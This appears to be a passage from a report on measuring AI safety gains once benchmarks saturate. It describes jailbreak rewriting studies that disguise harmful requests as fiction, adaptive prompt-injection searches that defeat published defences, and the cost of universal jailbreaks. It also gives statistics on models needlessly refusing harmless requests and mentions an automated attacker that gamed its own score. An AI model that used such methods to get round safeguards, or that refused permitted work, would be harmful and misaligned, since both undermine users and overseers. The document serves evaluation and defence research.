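Scores on the original requests showed little sign of these differences. For some companies, the paper reports the rate on the rewrites and how far it is from the original rate, which gives the original rate by subtraction. Moonshot's model went from about 1.6% on the original requests to 74.1% on the rewrites, while Anthropic's three models went from about 2.7% to 16.7%. The original scores alone would have slightly favored Moonshot.

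Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, ran a similar experiment on older benchmarks. They argue that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are full of wording that real attackers would avoid, such as open references to a crime or requests for ways to escape detection. They had GPT-5.1 remove this wording and move each request into a fictional setting, while keeping its purpose and details. They tested ten models on the originals and the rewrites, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. They added StrongREJECT to see whether the method worked on a benchmark they had not used to design it.

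| Benchmark | Prompts used | Average success, originals | Average success, rewrites | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 0.20 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | −0.11 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 0.42 |

Other accounts still quote averages from an earlier version of the paper. On AdvBench, these were 5.38% for the original prompts and 86.79% for the rewrites. On HarmBench, they were 13.79% and 79.83%. The earlier averages appear to cover only seven of the ten models, because those seven models' rates on the original prompts average exactly 5.38% and 13.79%. The other three models rarely failed on the original prompts, so adding them lowered the averages for those prompts, but the rewrites worked about as well on them as on the other seven.

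AdvBench has 520 prompts, but Golchin and Wetter used only 207 because many of the others were near copies. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 520 independent prompts would put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the true failure rate. With 207, the limit is about 1.4%.

### Does the order of the models carry over?

If the original prompts measured safety in general, models that failed less often on them should also fail less often on the rewrites. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the two failure rates, calculated from the results for each model. It would be 1 if the models ranked the same on both sets of prompts, 0 if the two rankings were unrelated and −1 if they were reversed.

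All three correlations are weak, but with ten models a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a real relationship. Floor effects also make the AdvBench order unreliable. Seven of the ten models failed on five or fewer of the original prompts, so their order could easily be due to chance. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no failures on the originals and the most on the rewrites, raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.58.

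HarmBench gives clearer evidence because some models failed often on its original prompts. A fast version of Grok 4 failed on 72 of 200, while GPT-4o failed on one. On the rewrites, Grok 4 failed on 160 and GPT-4o on 178. Grok 4 therefore did worse on the original prompts and GPT-4o did worse on the rewrites, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. At least for these two models, the original test poorly predicted how they respond to disguised requests, although it measured their responses to blunt ones well.

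### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Rewriting produces a harder list of prompts, but the list is still fixed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the system responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

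The researchers chose their method to suit each defence. In some cases, they trained a model to write attacks, rewarding it when an attack came closer to working. In others, a language model proposed attacks, a second model scored the results, and the first model improved on the best attacks. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

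The table shows some of their prompt-injection results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
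| GPT-5 Mini, PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B with extra training) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters meant to detect malicious text before the model acts on it. MetaSecAlign instead trains the model itself to resist prompt injection.

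The two attack columns measure slightly different things. The adaptive search counts as successful if any of its queries works, so some of the increase comes from repetition alone. But most successful searches needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed. With GPT-5 Mini and no defence, half of the successes came within 58 queries, by which point the attacker had broken about 38% of the scenarios.

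The competition shows how misleading an attempt-level rate can be under this kind of pressure. In one challenge, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with a defence called Spotlighting, which marks part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Yet at least one participant succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that the researchers also attacked with the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them.

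Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions can't change a plan already made, so this design would make the attack fail in most of the chosen scenarios. A near-zero rate for such a defence is more credible than one supported only by a list of failed attacks. However, these defences suit a limited set of tasks.

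### Could the harder tests be overcounting?

Rewriting a prompt may change the harm being tested. This is least likely in the AgentDojo tests, where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out a specific action, such as sending an email to the attacker's address, regardless of how the attack is worded.

Golchin and Wetter gave their judge the original harmful purpose and asked whether the response served it. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge also rated the details as usable in the real world. Some cases remain doubtful because a rewritten request can resemble one with innocent uses, such as asking for a sample scam message for a lesson on spotting scams. The response might help a scammer and still be a reasonable answer to the request as worded.

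Galisai and colleagues did less to rule this out. They instructed the rewriting model to preserve the harmful goal, but they report no separate check that it did. Their published judging prompt includes the model's response but not the request, so the judges could not compare the response with the original goal. Both rewriting studies would be more convincing with a control group of harmless requests rewritten in the same way. If a model could avoid the harmful answers only by also refusing the harmless rewrites, a high attack success rate would partly reflect the difficulty of refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

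Judges may also flag too many responses. Galisai and colleagues told theirs to choose "unsafe" when uncertain, and they don't report how often the judges agreed with human labels. The problem may be worse on the rewrites, because a long analysis of a strange text is harder to label than a plain refusal. Still, judge error probably can't explain most of the rise. If these judges were as inaccurate as the one Maple and colleagues tested, a measured rate of 55.14% would correspond to a true rate of about 38%, which is still ten times the measured rate on the original requests.

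On 100 responses, Golchin and Wetter's judge agreed with the majority view of three human experts 90 times on safety and 94 times on practicality. Even if all ten safety disagreements were false alarms, correcting for them would lower the average on the AdvBench rewrites only to about 78%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most responses belonged to the same class and a judge that always chose that class would also have scored well. However, the judge rated the originals only for safety and held the rewrites to a stricter standard, which would have made the rise look smaller.

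Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. This was a sensible check because one of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so a high score did not show that the defence had failed.

The last objection, that real attackers don't have unlimited tries, hardly applies to the two rewriting studies. Galisai and colleagues allowed only one message per attack, and the table's rates for Golchin and Wetter come from the first rewrite of each request. When Golchin and Wetter let GPT-5.1 revise its failed rewrites two to four more times, the attack success rate rose to at least 90% for every model on every benchmark.

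The objection matters more for Nasr and colleagues, who assumed an attacker with large resources. They were testing whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Against the filters, their search also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. A company that suspends accounts after a few failed attacks might stop many attackers before they succeed. But the attacks did not always depend on inside knowledge. Against MELON, which runs the model a second time to look for signs of an injection, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details.

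Readers should check what a developer means by an adaptive test, since even specialists can disagree about what counts as one. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 security studies. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 30 studies and agreed less consistently on whether a study had tested adaptive attacks than on any other feature they recorded.

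### Why a low score may not carry over

A near-zero score that does not hold on a harder test has at least three possible explanations. The developer may have trained the model on the benchmark or on similar prompts. The model or its filter may react to surface features, such as alarming words, instead of the harm. Or the original test may have been so easy that even an undefended model would have scored near zero.

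The third explanation is the easiest to check, because a tester only has to run the same test without the defence. GPT-5 Mini scored 0% on the fixed AgentDojo attack with each of seven defences, but it also scored 0% with no defence. Anyone who tested only the defended versions could have credited all seven defences for that score. When safety comes from the model's training, a tester can't switch it off, but can compare the model with an earlier version or a much weaker model. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, failed on only 9 of the 207 AdvBench prompts, which suggests that the prompts are easy to refuse.

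To check for training on the benchmark itself, a tester needs new prompts that are as blunt as the old ones and cover the same harms, preferably written after the model's training ended. None of the three studies ran this test. Golchin and Wetter infer from how well the rewrites worked that developers' safety training probably relies on the same conspicuous wording as the public benchmarks. MetaSecAlign gives more direct evidence about training on similar attacks. Its developers trained it on template attacks, and its failure rate on AgentDojo's template was 5%, compared with 35% for the model they started from, but the adaptive search still succeeded 96% of the time.

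Rewriting tests the surface-feature explanation best when the tester changes one feature at a time. Golchin and Wetter changed the wording and the setting together, so their results can't show how much of the rise came from removing alarming words and how much from moving the request into fiction. A tester could separate the two by using neutral wording in a realistic setting. Harmless requests that contain alarming words, like those in XSTest, provide a second test, because a model that reacts mainly to the words will refuse many of them.

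| Test | If the developer trained on the benchmark | If the system reacts to surface features | If the test was never hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, without the defence | Many failures | Many failures | Few failures |
| New prompts, equally blunt | More failures than on the old prompts | Few failures | Few failures |
| The same harms in less obvious words | Many failures | Many failures | Few or many |

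More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a model may learn to react to blunt wording because it was trained on thousands of blunt prompts. It would then do well on new blunt prompts and badly on rewrites, a pattern the table lists under surface features. The developer's remedy is much the same under either explanation, since the model needs more varied training.

### False gains and narrow ones

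A low score that doesn't hold on harder tests may still reflect some protection. If the defence blocks the kind of attack in the original test but does much less against other kinds, the gain is real but narrow. The gain is false if the defence adds no protection at all, as when the undefended model would have passed the test anyway.

PIGuard appears to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less against an adaptive search than against a fixed attack. The filter lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, a relative reduction of 100%. It lowered the adaptive search's success rate from 100% to 71%, a relative reduction of only 29%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also dropped from 74% to 39% with the filter.

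With GPT-5 Mini, the error was in the opposite direction, because the fixed attack failed to show a gain. Its success rate was 0% with or without PIGuard, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without the filter and 49% with it. The fixed attack's success rate was also 0% with PromptGuard, but that filter made no difference to the adaptive search. Because of the floor, the fixed attack could not distinguish PIGuard, which probably helped, from PromptGuard, which did not. Some of PIGuard's 26-point reduction may be luck, since the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and report that its results vary a lot between runs.

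MetaSecAlign's extra training barely changed how often the adaptive search succeeded, but it did raise the median number of queries from 14 to 37.

The value of a safety gain on one kind of request depends on how common that kind is. Galisai and colleagues found that models failed on an average of 3.84% of plain harmful requests and 55.14% of disguised ones. Suppose a new method halves the first rate for a model with these averages and leaves the second unchanged. If 1% of harmful requests are disguised, the method prevents 44% of all harmful outputs. If 10% are disguised, it prevents 19%, and if half are, it prevents only 3%. A benchmark of plain requests would show a 50% reduction in all three cases.

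Developers rarely publish the share of harmful requests that are disguised, so readers usually can't make this calculation. A developer can describe a narrow gain accurately by naming the attacks it covers. For example, a test of plainly worded requests can support the claim that harmful responses to such requests fell by half, but not the claim that harmful responses in general did.

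## Building a test that separates methods again

A developer whose benchmark has reached the floor can get measurable differences back in several ways, and each one changes what the score means.

| Change to the test | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | The failure rate where failures are common | Finding the cases, then replacing them as models improve | Cases taken from an older model's failures flatter the newer model |
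| More attempts per case | The chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once | Computing time | The judge gets more chances to make a mistake |
| Cost to break | The money or time an attacker needs | Skilled testers or a long automated search | A model that never fails gets only a lower bound |
| Severity scores | How harmful each response is | A more careful judge | The judge's scale may differ between topics or models |
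| Rare-event estimates | The chance of failures too rare to observe | Access to the model's probabilities or weights | The estimate relies on assumptions about queries that nobody tested |

### Harder cases

When OpenAI's standard prompts stopped showing progress, the company introduced its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use. At first these left plenty of room to measure improvement. But the October 2025 update to ChatGPT lowered the harmful-output rate on emotional reliance to 2.4%, so even a perfect successor could lower it by only another 2.4 points.

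OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published about five months later, describes new tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies, so every conversation can take a different course. OpenAI says these tests have been particularly helpful where earlier ones had become saturated. The Production Benchmarks still had some use, since they showed statistically significant gains over GPT-5.2 Thinking on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity.

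The scoring of the simulated conversations could bring back the ceiling effect. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, so a model that gives one harmful reply out of 20 in a conversation scores 95%. Counting the conversations that contain any harmful reply would leave more room for improvement and better reflect what happened to the user.

OpenAI also tried sampling ordinary conversations instead of hard ones. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,150 replies. This estimate is much closer to the rate users experience, but the method is poor at detecting small gains. Detecting a halving of the violation rate would take about 100,000 conversations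 per model. A labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would also produce about two false alarms for every real violation. OpenAI sensibly uses these estimates mainly to check for large regressions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder versions of the company's single-message tests. Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in total. The standard set has 6,000 handwritten prompts. In the harder tests, Anthropic made the purpose of the harmful requests less explicit and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. The table compares English results on the harder and standard prompts.

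| Model | Harmful responses, standard prompts | Harmful responses, harder prompts | Needless refusals, standard prompts | Needless refusals, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.38% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Models already scored near the ceiling on the harder harmful prompts when Anthropic first reported them. No model's harmful-output rate was even half a point higher than on the easier set, and the rate for Opus 4.6 was slightly lower. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because the harder one leaves out requests about high-yield explosives. The 0.1-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was statistically significant because the test was so large, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the responses.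 Much harder prompts were possible, since the literary disguises that Galisai and colleagues used succeeded 16.7% of the time against three Claude models.

The harder harmless prompts separated the models much better and nearly reversed their order. Sonnet 4.5 refused almost none of the standard harmless requests but 8.5% of the harder ones, apparently because it treated a long justification as a sign of deception. Opus 4.6 had the most needless refusals on the standard set but the fewest on the harder one, where its 0.04% rate leaves later models almost no room to improve.

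A test can also get harder without getting better at separating models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added long conversations about elections to a set of 300 single harmful requests, on which four of five models scored 100%. The conversations brought the scores down to between 88% and 93%, but there were only 120, from 12 scenarios. Even if all 120 were independent, a model that failed in 9% of them would have to cut its failure rate to about 1% before the test could reliably detect the gain.

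### Why an older model's failures make a biased test

Tests built from an older model's failures, like the Production Benchmarks, can exaggerate the next model's gain, a problem called selection bias.

Suppose an old model and a new model each have 100 weak points in a pool of 10,000 prompts, with 50 of them in common. Each model fails 90% of the time on its own weak points and 1% of the time on everything else, so both have an overall failure rate of 1.89%. The developer runs the old model once on the whole pool and keeps the 189 prompts it fails. About 90 of these are weak points, and the model would nearly always pass the other 99 on a second try.

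| Test | Old model | New model | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 prompts | 1.89% | 1.89% | None |
| The 189 chosen prompts, using the old model's original responses | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| The 189 chosen prompts, with new responses from both models | 43% | 22% | 48% |

Rerunning the old model removes part of the bias, because it passes most of the 99 prompts it first failed by chance. But the test still contains about 90 of the old model's weak points and only about 45 of the new model's, so the new model seems to halve the failure rate.

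OpenAI reports scores for the latest versions of its older models instead of counting their original failures, which deals with the part of the bias that comes from bad luck. The rest probably remains whenever an older model in the comparison helped to supply the test cases. It is fairer to compare two later models that supplied none of them.

Anthropic adopted the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark in 2026, after its previous benchmark stopped separating models. The new benchmark uses attacks that people developed against a group of target models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets, so Anthropic says Gemini's score is "not directly comparable" with the others. Some attacks also work on only a few models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) released 95 attacks from an earlier competition that had succeeded against Qwen but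 not against any closed-source model. Anthropic reduced this problem by choosing 1,130 attacks that worked on several targets.

The effect also appears in tests of ordinary language understanding. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used one model at a time to remove easy questions from four datasets, then tested 18 models on what remained. Scores generally fell, but much further for models built from the same base model as the filter. Rankings also changed with the choice of filter. On one dataset, most models had scored 80% to 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model did the filtering, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Scores had moved from the top of the scale towards the bottom, where chance again had a large effect on the rankings.

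Phang and colleagues also found that filtering disproportionately kept questions on which human labellers disagreed. A safety test built from failures could have a similar flaw. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response, the prompt enters the test as a hard case, and the next model gets credit for fixing a failure that never happened.

A developer can fix this by using fresh cases that nobody chose by looking at either model's results. The developer could sample conversations at random from the relevant topics, or have people write prompts to a fixed specification before running either model. In the invented example, a fresh sample would correctly show about 1.9% for both models. But this also brings the rates back near the floor, so the developer needs thousands of cases. As a compromise, the developer could use several unrelated models to find the hard prompts, then compare the old and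 new models on those.

The same bias affects the choice of a safety method. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving model updates, explains that the best score among many candidates is partly luck and tends to overstate the gain on new data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on 1,000 prompts, and none of them changes the true harmful-output rate of 2%. The average version has 20 failures, but the best has about 12, an apparent reduction of 40%. The developer can avoid this error by choosing the version on one set of prompts and measuring its gain on another.

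### Giving the attacker more attempts

Instead of changing the cases, a tester can allow more attempts at each one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When the result is small, it is close to k × p, so 15 attempts multiply a tiny rate by nearly 15. The table compares this prediction with Anthropic's results on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

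| Model | Success at one attempt | Predicted within 15 | Measured within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

All three measured rates are below the prediction, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt against Opus 4.8 has a 5% chance of success in one-tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is then 0.5%. Fifteen attempts at each scenario would break 54% of the vulnerable ones, or 5.4% of all scenarios, which is close to the measured 5.5%. If only 4% of scenarios are vulnerable for Opus 5, the same calculation gives 0.2% at one attempt and 2.1% within 15.

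Other mixtures would fit these results too, and rounding accounts for some of the shortfall. A rate that rounds to 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would lower the prediction for Opus 5 from 3.0% to 2.2%.

Allowing the attacker 15 attempts increases the gap between the two Claude models from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, but the relative reduction only rises from 60% to 64%. The extra attempts make the improvement easier to see without making it 12 times as large. A developer who quotes the 3.5 points should therefore say how many attempts the attacker had.

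More attempts widen the gap only up to a point. With independent attempts that succeed 0.5% of the time against one model and 0.2% against the other, the gap would peak at about 33 points after roughly 300 attempts. It would fall below two points by 2,000 attempts, when the attacker would nearly always succeed against both models. Extra attempts also can't make up for having few scenarios. The benchmark has 28, so in the illustration above Opus 4.8 is vulnerable in about three and Opus 5 in about one.

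Sampling many responses to the same prompt can separate models that tie when each prompt gets only one response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models the 313 plainly worded requests from StrongREJECT. For each request, they took one response in which the model always chose its most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 more.

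| Model | Requests with a harmful first response | Requests with any harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each failed on about five requests at first, but after 10,000 samples they had failed on about 232 and 200, respectively. The models' ranking can depend on how many samples the tester draws. Qwen failed on more requests than Llama at smaller sample sizes, and Llama overtook it only after about 1,000 samples per request.

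Sampling on this scale takes more than three million responses per model and an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still be flagged on about 63% of requests, which is almost exactly Qwen's score. The judge must have been more accurate than this on Olmo's responses, since it flagged only 17.9% of the requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' responses. Someone needs to read at least one flagged response per request before treating the difference between Llama and Qwen as real.

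A tester on a fixed budget can find failures efficiently by concentrating on the prompts most likely to produce them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines whether early results and similarities between prompts can identify these prompts. When comparing two models, however, the tester needs to sample both the same number of times on each prompt. Otherwise the model sampled more will tend to look less safe.

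### Measuring what it costs to break a model

A tester can also let the attack continue until it works and record how much money or time it took. FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, used this approach for a leaderboard it launched in July 2026. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity.

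| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 |

These costs separate Grok from Gemini, although a yes-or-no test would record both as broken. But they can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break. The $14,200 depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and the true cost could be $20,000 for one model and $20 million for the other. Suppose the search spends $14,200 on each model, and each dollar spent on a given model has the same chance of success. The search will fail 37% of the time on a model that costs $14,200 to break on average, and 99% of the time on one that costs $1.42 million, so one failed search can't reliably tell them apart.

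The lower bound is also less certain than it looks. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a search that finds nothing gives 95% confidence only that the average cost is above about a third of the money spent. If FAR.AI spent $14,200 on a model, the 95% lower bound would be about $4,700.

FAR.AI could keep searching until it finds a universal jailbreak for one model, or it could report partial successes. An attack that works on 70% of requests and one that works on 5% both fall short of a universal jailbreak, but they suggest very different levels of protection. Reporting the highest success rate against each model might therefore separate Fable 5 from Sol without further testing.

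A single price can hide large differences between domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a cost of only $24 for Grok's weakest domain. Prices also depend on the tester's tools and skill. FAR.AI used known techniques and left out more expensive attacks that adapt to the model, so a skilled attacker might break any of the four models for less. The estimates are more useful for comparing models under the same search than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

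The time an attack takes, like the money it costs, can separate models that attackers always manage to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that attackers had broken every system tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. An attack success rate of 100% would not have shown this improvement.

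Test results are hard to compare when the testers made different amounts of effort. Anthropic reports that one outside company spent about 100 hours attacking the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 and completed one task, while another spent about 16 hours and completed none. If one success per 100 hours is typical, testers who spend 16 hours will complete nothing 85% of the time.

### Grading how harmful a response is

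With a yes-or-no score, a response with one vague hint counts as harmless, just like a complete refusal, if the hint falls below the judge's threshold. A graded score preserves the difference between them. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 prompts, and each gives one response that scores 1. The first model also gives 30 responses that score 0.5, and the second gives three. All their other responses score 0. Counting only responses that score 1, both models have a harmful-output rate of 1%, but their average scores are 0.16 and 0.025. A developer could see that the second model is better without collecting more prompts.

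Averages can also hide the most serious failures. Eight responses that score 0.25 have the same total as two that score 1, although two complete sets of instructions could do far more damage than eight vague hints. A new method could improve the average by removing many minor failures while adding a serious one. Developers should report how many responses received each score as well as the average.

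Graded scores depend heavily on the judge. If a judge scores 4% of good refusals at 0.25, perhaps because they mention the topic in some detail, the average rises by 0.01, as much as one fully harmful response in 100 would add. A new model that writes longer refusals could then look worse without being less safe. Scores may also mean different things on different topics. Anthropic grades long conversations with a separate set of criteria for each kind of risk, and warns against comparing scores across risks.

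Anthropic also uses a graded test to measure how much harm a model could do if its safety training failed. It asks models to run a simulated political influence campaign and scores their work out of 32. The normal versions all refuse, so a refusal rate can't separate them. But in a voter-suppression scenario, versions with reduced safety training had median scores of 18.5 for Sonnet 5, 21 for Opus 4.8, 23.5 for Opus 5 and 24 for Mythos 5. These scores measure capability, so they can show that a safeguard has become more important, but not that it works better.

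### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If harmful outputs are too rare to appear in a test, a developer can try to estimate their probability from harmless responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query may get a refusal every time a tester tries it and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

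Language models calculate a probability for every possible next word, so a developer can work out the chance of one specific harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it. The developer does this for each query in a test and looks at the queries with the highest probabilities. In a larger set of queries, the highest probability will usually be greater. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern, which they extrapolate in four steps:

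1. Calculate the elicitation probability p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

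Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.1%. At these two thresholds, −ln p is 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If this trend continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 5.18 and then 3.89, so the worst of 10,000 queries should succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

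Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for help with 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were far off.

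Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

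Forecasts like these can show a developer that a failure is likely once millions of people use a model. They are less suitable for comparing safety methods, because a method that halves the failure rate changes it by much less than a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues tried a similar comparison, forecasting which of two models would write the more effective attacks on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true difference was more than a factor of 100.

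The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as later queries. It doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures, and the researchers never tested it on increases of more than about a thousandfold. They also acknowledge that much depends on the ten highest scores, which can change a lot from one set of test queries to another.

**Sampling from an unsafe copy.** Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the tiny probability of a harmful response to one query without sampling thousands of responses. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes, so that harmful responses become common. They then correct for the change by weighting each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

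Suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time, and each of those responses is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated probability of a harmful response from the original model is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of this size with 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. Overall, their method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

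This could help a developer compare two versions of a model on prompts where neither visibly fails. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for leading models, and it still relies on an automated judge. It can also miss a kind of harmful response that the original model occasionally gives but the unsafe version almost never does, which usually makes the estimate too low.

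A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst results among the other 70% with good accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because rewrites of the same request probably appeared in both groups.

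Later papers citing this work include *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). The last matters most for outside testers, who can usually see only a model's responses.

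## A worked example of reading and reporting a safety gain

Readers of a system card usually can't add prompts, rerun an attack or test the judge, but if the card gives counts, they can work out how large a gain is and how much of it might be chance. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is a good example because it often gives the number of scenarios alongside the percentage. Anthropic concludes that the model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, handle harmful requests about equally well, and that the largest gains are in resistance to prompt injection.

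The table restates the main results as failure rates. Both models had extended thinking on for the injection results and no system prompt for the last three rows.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | −6.5 points | −92% |
| Coding, scenarios | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | −25 points | −43% |
| Computer use, attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | −6.6 points | −92% |
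| Computer use, scenarios | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | −43 points | −86% |
| Browser, no safeguards, scenarios | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | −54 points | −86% |
| Browser, with safeguards, scenarios | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 | −0.8 points | −100% |
| Single harmful requests | 2.54% | 3.66% | +1.1 points | +44% |
| Self-harm, single requests | 0.72% | 0.72% | None | None |
| Self-harm, conversations | 39% | 31% | −8 points | −21% |

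Both columns come from the same card. Anthropic warns that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating its tests. A reader who took the Opus 4.8 figures from that model's own card could be comparing results from two different tests.

### Coding: a 92% reduction and a 43% reduction

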